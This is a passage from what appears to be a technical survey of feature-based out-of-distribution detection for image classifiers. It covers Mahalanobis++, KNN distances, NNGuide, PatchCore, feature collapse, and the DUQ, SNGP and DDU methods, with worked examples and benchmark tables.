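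The same weakness explains why the Mahalanobis distance fails on some very easy inputs. It failed many of the 17 tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues built from synthetic images such as noise and plain colors. These images contain little variation, so they tend to produce weak activations and short feature vectors. In many models, however, photographs of new objects produce longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs do. Neither a short nor a long feature vector is therefore, by itself, a dependable sign of unfamiliarity.

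### Normalizing the features

Müller and Hein proposed a remedy, Mahalanobis++, that divides every feature vector by its length (L2 normalization), so that (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). The detector then fits the class means and the tied covariance to the normalized vectors. It also normalizes the feature vector of each new input before measuring the distance. Earlier methods had normalized features in networks trained with normalization, but Müller and Hein normalized them in ordinary networks after training.

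They checked whether normalized features fit the assumptions better. To make a quantile plot, they subtracted the class means, standardized the features along a single direction, sorted the values and plotted them against the values expected from a Gaussian. A Gaussian sample gives a straight line. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, a vision transformer, had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would have, and normalization brought both closer to the line.

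The second check used their measure of how far class variances depart from the shared one, which is the squared relative difference averaged over classes and directions. Normalization lowered it from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. Taking square roots, a class's variance in a given direction typically differed from the shared one by about half before normalization for SwinV2-B and by about a third afterwards, so the fit improved but was still far from exact.

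Detection improved for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models. These are the average FPR95 values over all of them, where the first column covers five OOD sets and NINCO is one of the five:

| Score | All five sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| RMD with normalized features | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Once the features are normalized, subtracting the background distance no longer helps on average. The two scores perform almost equally well on NINCO, but RMD is four points worse over all five sets.

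One model, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together, inflates the averages. Normalization lowered its FPR95 from 95.5% with the plain distance to 44.5%. Without that model, the mean gain falls from 7.6 points to about 6.6, which is still large. Normalization also helped on the 17 tests with synthetic images, where Müller and Hein count an FPR95 above 10% as a failure. Before normalization, ConvNeXtV2, SwinV2 and a CLIP vision transformer failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests. With normalized features, all three models passed every test.

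Two of the three models that did not improve are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Normalization raised their FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base size and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large size. Their features already had nearly equal lengths, and their class variances agreed about as well before normalization as after. This property depends on details of training. A model fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but with a different learning rate and augmentation, had an FPR95 of 54.2%, which normalization reduced to 38.2%.

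The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its near-OOD average improved by ten points, but its far-OOD average worsened from 32.2% to 43.0%. For this network, the length of the feature vector, which normalization removes, apparently helped to identify images that look very different.

### Removing only part of the length

Normalization does not have to be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector z by a power β of its length:

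φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β), and the direction does not change. With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 9 become vectors of length 2 and 3, so the difference in length shrinks. A negative β exaggerates the differences. The best β varied widely across models and OOD sets.

The method chooses β from ID data alone. For each value on a grid from −2 to 2, it rescales the features and measures two properties of their geometry. The first is the local intrinsic dimension (LID), which is the number of directions in which the data extend around a point. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from a feature vector to its k nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate is

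LID = −1 / (average over j of log(r_j / r_k)),

with k = 50. In high-dimensional data most of these neighbors are almost as far away as the k-th, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Averaging over the data gives a number m. The second property is how quickly the within-class variance falls off from one direction to the next. The method sorts the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest, fits a straight line to their logarithms, and takes the steepness |s| of that line.

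It then multiplies the two. Across models with unscaled features, Janiak and colleagues found that a lower product m|s| went with a lower FPR95, with a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. Yet the method picks the β at the most pronounced peak or trough within the grid, usually a peak, rather than the β with the lowest product. They point out that a relationship between models need not hold within a single model as β changes.

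They justify the choice with a theory about how much the scores of familiar inputs vary. But a formula meant to predict this variation, with three terms fitted separately to each model, had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the actual variation, so the support for the rule is mostly how well it works.

On 12 ImageNet models, the FPR95 averaged 37.2% with unscaled features, 36.0% with L2 normalization and 35.3% with the chosen power. On the full set of 21 models, the averages were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%. Most of the chosen power's advantage over L2 normalization in the smaller set comes from two augreg vision transformers, whose FPR95 rose by about three points with normalization but barely changed with the chosen power. On the other ten models, the chosen power's average FPR95 was only about 0.2 points lower than that of L2 normalization. The rule can also select a power that performs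 worse than either alternative. For a large EVA02 model, the FPR95 was 37.0% with unscaled features, 37.8% with L2 normalization and 40.2% with the chosen power.

L2 normalization gained only 1.2 points on Janiak and colleagues' 12 models, compared with 7.6 in Müller and Hein's tests, partly because the two studies used different models. Müller and Hein included SwinV2 and many convolutional networks, where gains of around ten points were common. Janiak and colleagues tested only transformers, none of them SwinV2, and three of the 12 used the augreg recipe.

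The selection explains only about half of the difference. Judging by their names, nine of the 12 models appear in both studies. For those nine, the average gain from normalization was 4.3 points in Müller and Hein's tests and 1.1 in those of Janiak and colleagues. The two groups must have run similar models differently. The large EVA02 model, for example, classified 90.1% of ImageNet images correctly in the earlier study and 84.8% in the later one, and its FPR95 with unscaled features was 19.7% and 37.0%, respectively. Differences in image size or preprocessing could cause gaps like these. Both studies found that normalization helps on average, but the size of the benefit is uncertain until somebody resolves these gaps.

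### Distances to all the classes, and a covariance for each

Mahalanobis++ computes a distance to every class and uses only the smallest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the variance of these distances across classes. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, while an OOD image is more nearly equidistant. Suppose the squared distances to three classes are 2, 20 and 20 for one image and 2, 8 and 8 for another. The smallest distance is the same, but the variances are 72 and 8, so the second image looks less familiar. With larger values again meaning less familiar, the score is

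min_c D_c²(x) − α · Var_c(D_c²(x)),

computed on L2-normalized features.

The variance term lowered the average FPR95 across three ImageNet networks from 47.4% to 44.7%. It is useful only as a supplement, since the variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9%. Its weight α also needs tuning. Kim and Yoon tuned it on validation data that include OOD images, although a version without α did about as well on a ResNet-50.

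Their theory assumes that training pushes the class means to equal distances from one another, which for C classes requires at least C − 1 feature dimensions. The vision transformer they tested has 768 features for 1,000 classes, fewer than the 999 required. Its AUROC rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two networks.

A detector can also drop the tied covariance. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Cowan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mixture model that always gives some probability to an unseen class. The probability that an input belongs to known class c is proportional to the number of training examples in c times the density that c gives to the input. The probability that it belongs to a new class is proportional to a constant times the density averaged over all the classes the model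 considers possible beforehand. If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, have many examples each, and lie far apart relative to their width, the log odds of "known" against "new" closely track RMD. The background Gaussian then describes where a new class might appear.

Linderman and colleagues also tested the assumption of a tied covariance by comparing the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer. The matrices differed by more than sampling error could explain. The alternative Linderman and colleagues propose gives each class its own covariance matrix but draws all of these from a common prior. A stronger prior makes the matrices more alike, and identical at the limit. The method learns the prior's strength from the training data. This is similar to shrinkage, except that it pulls each class's covariance toward the shared one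 instead of toward a multiple of the identity matrix. The full matrices could still overfit when there were many features, so they also built versions with diagonal matrices. They report improvements mainly where the classes differ in covariance and have few examples each.

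## Distance to the nearest training examples

The scores so far all summarize the training features with Gaussians, which often fit poorly. When Sun and colleagues ran a standard test of normality on the features of each class, the classes failed it. Their detector, deep KNN, assumes nothing about the shape of the data. It keeps the training features themselves and measures how far a new input is from them:

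1. Run the training examples through the network, L2-normalize their penultimate feature vectors, and store the results.
2. Compute the feature vector of the new input and normalize it too. Call the result z.
3. Find the distance r_k(z) from z to the k-th closest stored vector. This is the score.
4. Reject the input if the score is above the 95% threshold.

For vectors u and v of length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them:

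‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2uᵀv = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. Finding the smallest distance is therefore the same as finding the largest cosine.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, scored inputs by their neighbors in feature space. Each of the k nearest training examples gets a weight of e^(−distance), and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the class the network predicted. If two neighbors of that class are at distance 1 and a neighbor of another class is at distance 2, the score is 0.84. Distances of 11, 11 and 12 would give the same score, so it measures whether the neighbors agree on a class more than how close they are to the input.

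One test of the neighbor score used a network trained on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, with house numbers as the OOD set. After ordinary training, the neighbor score had an AUROC of 79.8%, slightly lower than the 81.0% for the entropy of the softmax probabilities. It scored higher than entropy only when the training was changed. For example, with adversarial examples added, the neighbor score had an AUROC of 90.1% and entropy had 87.0%.

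### From neighbors to density

To turn a KNN distance into a density, suppose that k of the n training examples lie within distance r of a point. That ball holds a share k/n of the data, and density is probability per unit of volume, so the estimate is

p̂ = k / (n · V(r)),

where V(r) is the volume of the ball. In two dimensions, with 1,000 training examples, finding ten of them within a distance of 0.1 gives a density of 0.01/0.0314 ≈ 0.32. If the tenth is at a distance of 0.2, the area is four times as large and the density is only 0.08. Normalized vectors with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so for small r the volume grows as r^(m−1). The estimate always falls as r_k rises, so ranking inputs by KNN distance or by estimated density gives the same order.

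Sun and colleagues used this to prove that their detector makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, the best possible one, with estimated densities in place of the true ones. They assume that a share ε of the test inputs is OOD. The features of these inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere that the ID density is below some cutoff, and never fall anywhere else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features z is ID is

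(1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

Above the cutoff, p_out is zero and the probability is 1. Below it, p_out is constant, so the probability rises with p_in. Thresholding this probability is therefore equivalent to thresholding p_in, or to thresholding the KNN distance when the neighbor estimate replaces p_in.

Much of the result is assumed, because the theorem puts the cutoff exactly at the detector's threshold and so rules out OOD inputs in regions crowded with training examples. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the features of dogs fell among those of cats.

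The estimate also approaches the true density only as k grows and k/n shrinks, and the bound on its error contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). In the CIFAR-10 experiments, k was 50, n was 50,000 and m was 512, so this term was 0.987. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a k/n of 10⁻⁵¹¹. The bound describes the worst case, so the detector may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

### The 2022 results

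Sun and colleagues compared KNN with the Mahalanobis distance on two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training. The other had supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. iSUN and Places365, like LSUN, consist mainly of scene photographs. The figures are FPR95:

| OOD set | Mahalanobis, ordinary | KNN, ordinary | Mahalanobis, contrastive | KNN, contrastive |
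|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| LSUN | 67.7% | 18.5% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 20.1% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 23.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 11.1% |

With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis distance did better than KNN on three of the five sets but failed so badly on the other two that KNN had the better average. With contrastive training, KNN did worse only on SVHN. Contrastive training helped both detectors more than switching from one to the other did. On the near-OOD test, CIFAR-100, the contrastive network had an FPR95 of 38.8% with KNN and 45.5% with the Mahalanobis distance.

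The gap was larger on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and four OOD sets. KNN lowered the average FPR95 from 87.4% to 54.7% with ordinary training, and from 63.2% to 38.5% with contrastive training. However, ODIN averaged 56.5% on the ordinarily trained network and beat KNN on three of the four sets. KNN's average was slightly lower only because of the texture photographs, where its FPR95 was 10.9% and ODIN's was 50.2%. KNN also beat the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, but *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) reports the opposite order on a model of the same type.

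### Normalization, k and the size of the store

KNN depends heavily on L2 normalization. On the contrastive ImageNet network, leaving it out raised the FPR95 by 61 points, so the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images in this network, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 30 with a cosine of 0.9 are 13.4 apart, while two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 are only 10 apart.

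The best k grew with the number of stored examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, where 1,000 is most of the training images in a class. When they stored a random 1% of ImageNet, the best k fell to 10, which is the same fraction of the stored examples. Averaging the distances to the k nearest examples worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

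Random subsampling barely reduced accuracy. The contrastive network's FPR95 was 39.2% with 1% of ImageNet and 38.5% with the full set. Mandelbaum and Weinshall had also cut their stored set to 5% without losing accuracy, by selecting which examples to keep.

The store of training vectors can be large. At four bytes per number, 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up about 10 gigabytes, while the class means and tied covariance of the Mahalanobis distance take up about 25 megabytes. Subsampling to 1% reduces the store to about 100 megabytes.

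Search time is less of a problem with a fast search library. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for KNN with the full ImageNet store and 7.0 with 1% of it. The top softmax probability also took 7.0, and their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8. But Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needed 258 seconds to process five OOD sets with KNN and 75 with SSD, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. Whether KNN or a Mahalanobis detector is slower evidently depends on the implementation.

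### Uneven classes and stray examples

KNN uses one threshold for all classes, even if some are much more spread out than others. An ordinary member of a spread-out class may be farther from its neighbors than an OOD input is from a compact class. Small classes are also a problem, because if a class has fewer than k stored examples, the k-th neighbor must come from another class.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbor in each class, using logits as the features. It takes the smallest of these distances and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. Searching each class separately prevents a large class from supplying all the neighbors, but members of a widely spread class still get larger distances.

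An older method, the local outlier factor, corrects for spread directly by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, its FPR95 was 40.1%, worse than KNN's 11.1%. Contrastive training may already make the classes compact enough that the correction mostly adds noise.

Stray training examples can make the detector miss OOD inputs. A mislabeled or unusual photograph may have features far from the rest of its class, and an OOD input that lands near it will seem familiar because the distance between them is small. Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor instead of the first protects against a single stray example, but not against k or more of them close together.

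Liu and colleagues therefore clip extreme values in the stored features. For each feature, they compute the mean of the stored values and set a limit on the distance from it, so that a chosen percentage of the values fall within the limit. They move any value outside the limit back to it. With a mean of 0.5 and a limit of 0.4, a stored value of 1.3 becomes 0.9. They leave the features of new inputs unchanged. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, clipping lowered KNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, from 30.4% to 24.7%. The percentage needs tuning, because a tight limit also removes differences that the detector needs.

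### When all distances look alike

In high dimensions, the distances between random points are nearly equal. The cosine of two random unit vectors with 512 entries averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so about 95% of the distances are between 1.35 and 1.48. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If 50,000 points are spread evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains ten of them needs sides of 0.9958.

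Trained features are not spread evenly, so the problem is milder in practice. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) found in *Far Away in the Deep Space* that neighbor distances in networks for road scenes did not collapse to a single value. Using fewer feature dimensions improved detection with a convolutional network but worsened it with a vision transformer that had the same default number of dimensions. The number of dimensions alone therefore can't explain how well detection works.

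Ghosal and colleagues change the training so that each class depends on fewer features. A class's logit is normally the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Their method, subspace nearest neighbor, keeps only the largest terms of this sum for each class and input. If the terms for "dog" are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and the method keeps two, the logit is 5 instead of 4.5. Despite the method's name, the detector then computes the ordinary KNN distance on the retrained network's whole feature vector.

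With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3% and left classification accuracy about the same. Keeping a quarter of the terms worked best, and 5% was too few. Keeping a random quarter gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, so about a third of the reduction did not depend on selecting the relevant features. The main drawback is that the network has to be retrained, so this is not a post-hoc detector.

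### Adding the classifier's confidence

An OOD image can also fall in a narrow gap between two classes, as a fox might for a classifier of cats and dogs. Park and colleagues argue that KNN misses such images because training examples are close by on both sides. The classifier tends to be unsure there, but it can be very confident about images far from all the training data. Their method, NNGuide, combines the two signals:

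S(x) = s(x) · (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z).

Here s(x) is the classifier's confidence in the new input, and sᵢ is its confidence in stored example i. The usual confidence measure is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The sum in S covers the k stored examples with the largest products sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z), and a large S means the input is familiar. A stored example with a confidence of 12 and a cosine of 0.5 contributes 6, while one with a confidence of 5 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 4.5. The method therefore gives more weight to stored examples that the classifier recognizes clearly than to stray ones.

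On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a store of 1% of the training images, the average FPR95 over five OOD sets was:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| KNN | 42.7% |
| Energy score | 40.0% |
| Simple product of the two | 33.5% |
| NNGuide without confidence weights in the store | 36.2% |
| Weighted neighbor term alone | 30.3% |
| NNGuide | 27.8% |

Most of the gain over KNN comes from weighting the stored examples, since the neighbor term alone reaches 30.3%. The benefit depends on a good classifier. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NNGuide had an FPR95 of 64.6%, only slightly lower than the energy score's 66.3%.

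NNGuide can also do worse than KNN on far-OOD inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its FPR95 was lower than KNN's on iNaturalist (12.2% versus 30.4%) but higher on textures (24.7% versus 15.6%). Editing the store reduced NNGuide's rates to 8.7% and 20.4%, respectively.

### Scoring patches instead of whole images

A scratch on a metal part may hardly change the feature vector of the whole image, so inspection systems compare small patches instead. PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), stores patch features from images of flawless products. It takes these features from the middle layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet because the last layers are too specialized to ImageNet's classes.

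In a typical case described in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 images produce about 200,000 vectors. PatchCore keeps a subset of these, using a greedy method meant to leave every original patch close to one that was kept. Random sampling can miss small clusters, such as the patches around a single screw, and the detector would then flag normal screws as defects.

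In this 2026 version, each patch's score is its average distance to the nine nearest stored patches, and the image's score is the largest patch score. If one patch scores 5 and the other 783 score 1, the image scores 5, whereas the average patch score is 1.005. The patch scores also form a map that shows where the defect is.

Recent systems have kept this design but replaced the network with frozen foundation models. *SuperADD* (2026), for example, uses DINOv3. Khan and Krawczyk (2025) describe a version that needs only a few reference images in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. It scores each patch as one minus its cosine similarity to the nearest stored patch, which equals half the squared distance between the normalized vectors. The image's score is the average of the top 1% of patch scores, which depends less on any single patch than the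 maximum does.

Road scenes are harder because normal images vary much more. Galesso and colleagues stored 100,000 local features from a network that labels every pixel, and scored each position by its average distance to the three nearest stored features. They measured average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds. On RoadAnomaly, a set of street photographs with unexpected objects such as animals, a vision transformer scored 79.5% with neighbor distances and 56.4% with the energy score. A ResNet-50 scored 27.8% and 28.6%, so the advantage of neighbor distances depended on the features.

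The patches also limit how small an object the detector can find. On a test with small obstacles such as lost cargo, adding the neighbor distances to the energy score gave the best average precision among methods trained without examples of anomalies, but a higher false positive rate than several other methods. Galesso and colleagues attribute the higher false positive rate to the transformer's coarse grid of patches.

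## Fitting a density to the features, and the problem of feature collapse

The KNN distance estimates a density without assuming a shape for the data. Another option keeps one Gaussian per class, gives each its own mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, and adds up the classes. If class c makes up a share π_c of the training data and N stands for the Gaussian density, the density of a feature vector z is

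q(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_C N(z; μ_C, Σ_C),

and the detector flags inputs for which q(z) is low. The logarithm of one class's term is

log π_c − ½ D_c²(z) − ½ log det Σ_c − (d/2) log 2π.

When each class has its own covariance, the determinant lowers the density of widely spread classes, whereas a tied covariance makes it the same for every class. The effect grows with the number of features. If one class has standard deviations 10% larger than another's in every one of 512 dimensions, its log density at the same Mahalanobis distance is lower by 512 × log 1.1 ≈ 49. The log density has a standard deviation of only about 16 among the members of a single Gaussian class, so one threshold for all classes would mostly reject members of the broader class. Class frequency matters much less, since being ten times rarer lowers a class's log density by only 2.3.

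### Unfamiliar, or only ambiguous

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a detector called DDU on this mixture. It separates two reasons for doubting a prediction. An input may be unlike the training data, which more data could remedy (epistemic uncertainty), or it may be truly ambiguous between known classes, like a scrawl between a 4 and a 9 (aleatoric uncertainty). DDU works as follows:

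1. Train a classifier in the usual way, but with limits on how much its layers can stretch distances.
2. Fit the mixture to its penultimate features.
3. Reject a new input if q(z) is low.
4. Otherwise compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C). This is 0 if one class has all the probability and 0.69 if two classes share it equally. High entropy marks a familiar but ambiguous input.

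To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues mixed ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of artificial ones that blend two digits, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD set. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 83% to 84% on all three networks, because it was high for ambiguous digits as well as for many of the clothes. The feature density reached 99.9% on a ResNet-18 trained with the limits, but only 89.0% on VGG-16, a network without residual connections, and 71.4% on LeNet, a small older network, where it did worse than entropy. They fitted the density the same way each time, so the difference must come from the features.

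### What a classifier may discard

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named the likely cause feature collapse, which means that a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Their example has two input variables, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. A classifier can therefore discard x₂ without losing any accuracy.

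The second value of the input (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from the mean, but if the network's only feature is x₁, this input has exactly the same feature value as (1, 0). Any score computed from that feature, whether a distance, a neighbor count or a density, must be the same for both inputs, even with a better density estimator.

Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about the unusual value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. We can't tell from the training labels which case applies.

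Collapse can also happen without an irrelevant variable. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an unconstrained network learned to separate two round clusters in a plane. It squashed the plane almost onto a line and mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

### Bounding how distances change

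The usual remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require that for any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound prevents collapse. With L₁ = 0.5, the features of (1, 1000) and (1, 0) would have to be at least 500 apart. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would hurt accuracy on new data. It isn't enough alone, because a network that maps every input to the same vector satisfies it perfectly.

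Residual connections and spectral normalization together can provide both bounds. A residual block computes x + g(x), where x is its input and g is the function its layers compute. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and spectral normalization scales the weights down to keep this norm below a limit. If g changes distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, the whole block changes them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.1, a distance that passes through twelve blocks ends up between 0.28 and 3.14 times its original size.

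Real networks don't fully meet these conditions. In the digit experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit to 3, which is too loose to guarantee any lower bound. Batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel, can also stretch distances. In trained ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured factors of up to about 12.

A more basic obstacle is the reduction in dimension. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the Wide-ResNet in many of these experiments reduces it to 640. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can keep all distinct inputs apart, so the lower bound can hold at best on a smaller set of inputs, such as natural photographs. Unfamiliar inputs may well lie outside that set. The limits on the weights also control how much the features change relative to pixel distance. By that measure, a shifted photograph of a cat can be farther from the original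 than a photograph of another animal is.

### DUQ and SNGP

The 2020 paper on collapse introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces the softmax layer with distances to one learned center e_c per class:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ sets the scale. K_c is 1 at the center and falls toward 0 with distance, so an input is unfamiliar if all its K_c values are small. Training also penalizes the network when the length of the gradient of the summed K_c with respect to the input is well above or below 1.

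van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why this prevents collapse speculative, because the penalty has no effect on directions perpendicular to the gradient. A function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂ has a gradient of length exactly 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty.

The penalty improved detection in one test and made little difference in another. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary softmax network. It also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. For a network trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was already 94.8% without the penalty and at most 95.5% with it. The penalty also made each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data take almost four times as long. On larger problems, training could fail. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* leaves DUQ out of its CIFAR-100 results for this reason,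 and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and attributes it to the gradient penalty.

Liu, Lin and colleagues' own method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It constrains the hidden layers with spectral normalization and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions come with a variance. For an input x, the variance has the form

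1 − kᵀVk,

where V is a matrix computed from the training data and the i-th entry of k is exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / 2), which measures closeness to training example i. Far from all the examples, k is nearly zero and the variance approaches 1, which pulls the class probabilities toward equality.

Spectral normalization and a Gaussian process last layer are both necessary. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested each separately on a dataset of two interlocking crescents. With spectral normalization alone, the ordinary last layer still made confident predictions far from the data. When they used only the Gaussian process, feature collapse gave distant points features close to those of the training data.

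SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, because the exact version would take too much computation. van Amersfoort and colleagues showed a drawback of this approximation in a one-dimensional example. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was appropriately high in a region without data. With a million points, still none of them in that region, its uncertainty there became low. Their alternative, DUE, summarizes the training data with a small set of learned points, and its uncertainty in the region stayed high in both cases.

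### How much the constraints helped

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on the same Wide-ResNet. The ensemble in the table averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks and uses their entropy, and Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 runs, with the training set first:

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
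|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | – | – |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| DDU without spectral normalization | 96.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

DDU matched or beat the ensemble on three of the four pairs with about a fifth of the compute. Spectral normalization made a clear difference only on CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet. It made almost no difference on VGG-16, where the density did slightly worse than softmax entropy when the training set was CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. That is plausible, but VGG-16 is also less accurate than the Wide-ResNet and differs from it in other ways.

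The table has no row for the Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance on the same network, so it can't show how much the separate covariance matrices contributed. The 2021 paper on collapse reports that an earlier method, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network, had an AUROC of 49.8% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without the constraints and 95.9% with them. The unconstrained network was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a Wide-ResNet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints either.

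These methods remain in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DDU and DUQ. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls DDU considerably easier to implement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and says it matches ensembles. In the table, however, SNGP trails the ensemble on three of the four pairs.

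### The mixture at ImageNet scale

Such a mixture is hard to fit to an existing ImageNet network because a class often has fewer training images than the network has features, which makes the class's covariance matrix singular. The determinant is then zero, so the Gaussian has no density until one regularizes the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal. That constant sets how much weight the density gives to the hundreds of directions in which the class's training images do not vary. The same problem arises on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 training images and the Wide-ResNet has 640 features.

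The mixture also takes a lot of memory and computation. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, a thousand full matrices take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Computing all thousand distances for one image takes about four billion multiplications, roughly as many as running the ResNet-50.

The ImageNet results were also weak. Mukhoti and colleagues used ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because an ImageNet classifier was confidently wrong about them. DDU had an AUROC of 59.4% with a ResNet-50, 63.2% with a wider ResNet and 51.7% with VGG-16. Softmax entropy was close to 50% on all three, as expected given how the images were chosen.

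### Flows on features

A normalizing flow can replace the Gaussians with a more flexible shape. It is an invertible network that turns data into simple noise, and its density follows from how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. In a masked autoregressive flow, each feature zᵢ becomes

uᵢ = (zᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where a network computes the shift mᵢ and the scale sᵢ from the features before zᵢ. The log density of z is then the sum over all features of log φ(uᵢ) − log sᵢ, where φ is the standard bell curve. If every shift is a linear function of the earlier features and every scale is constant, this is an ordinary Gaussian.

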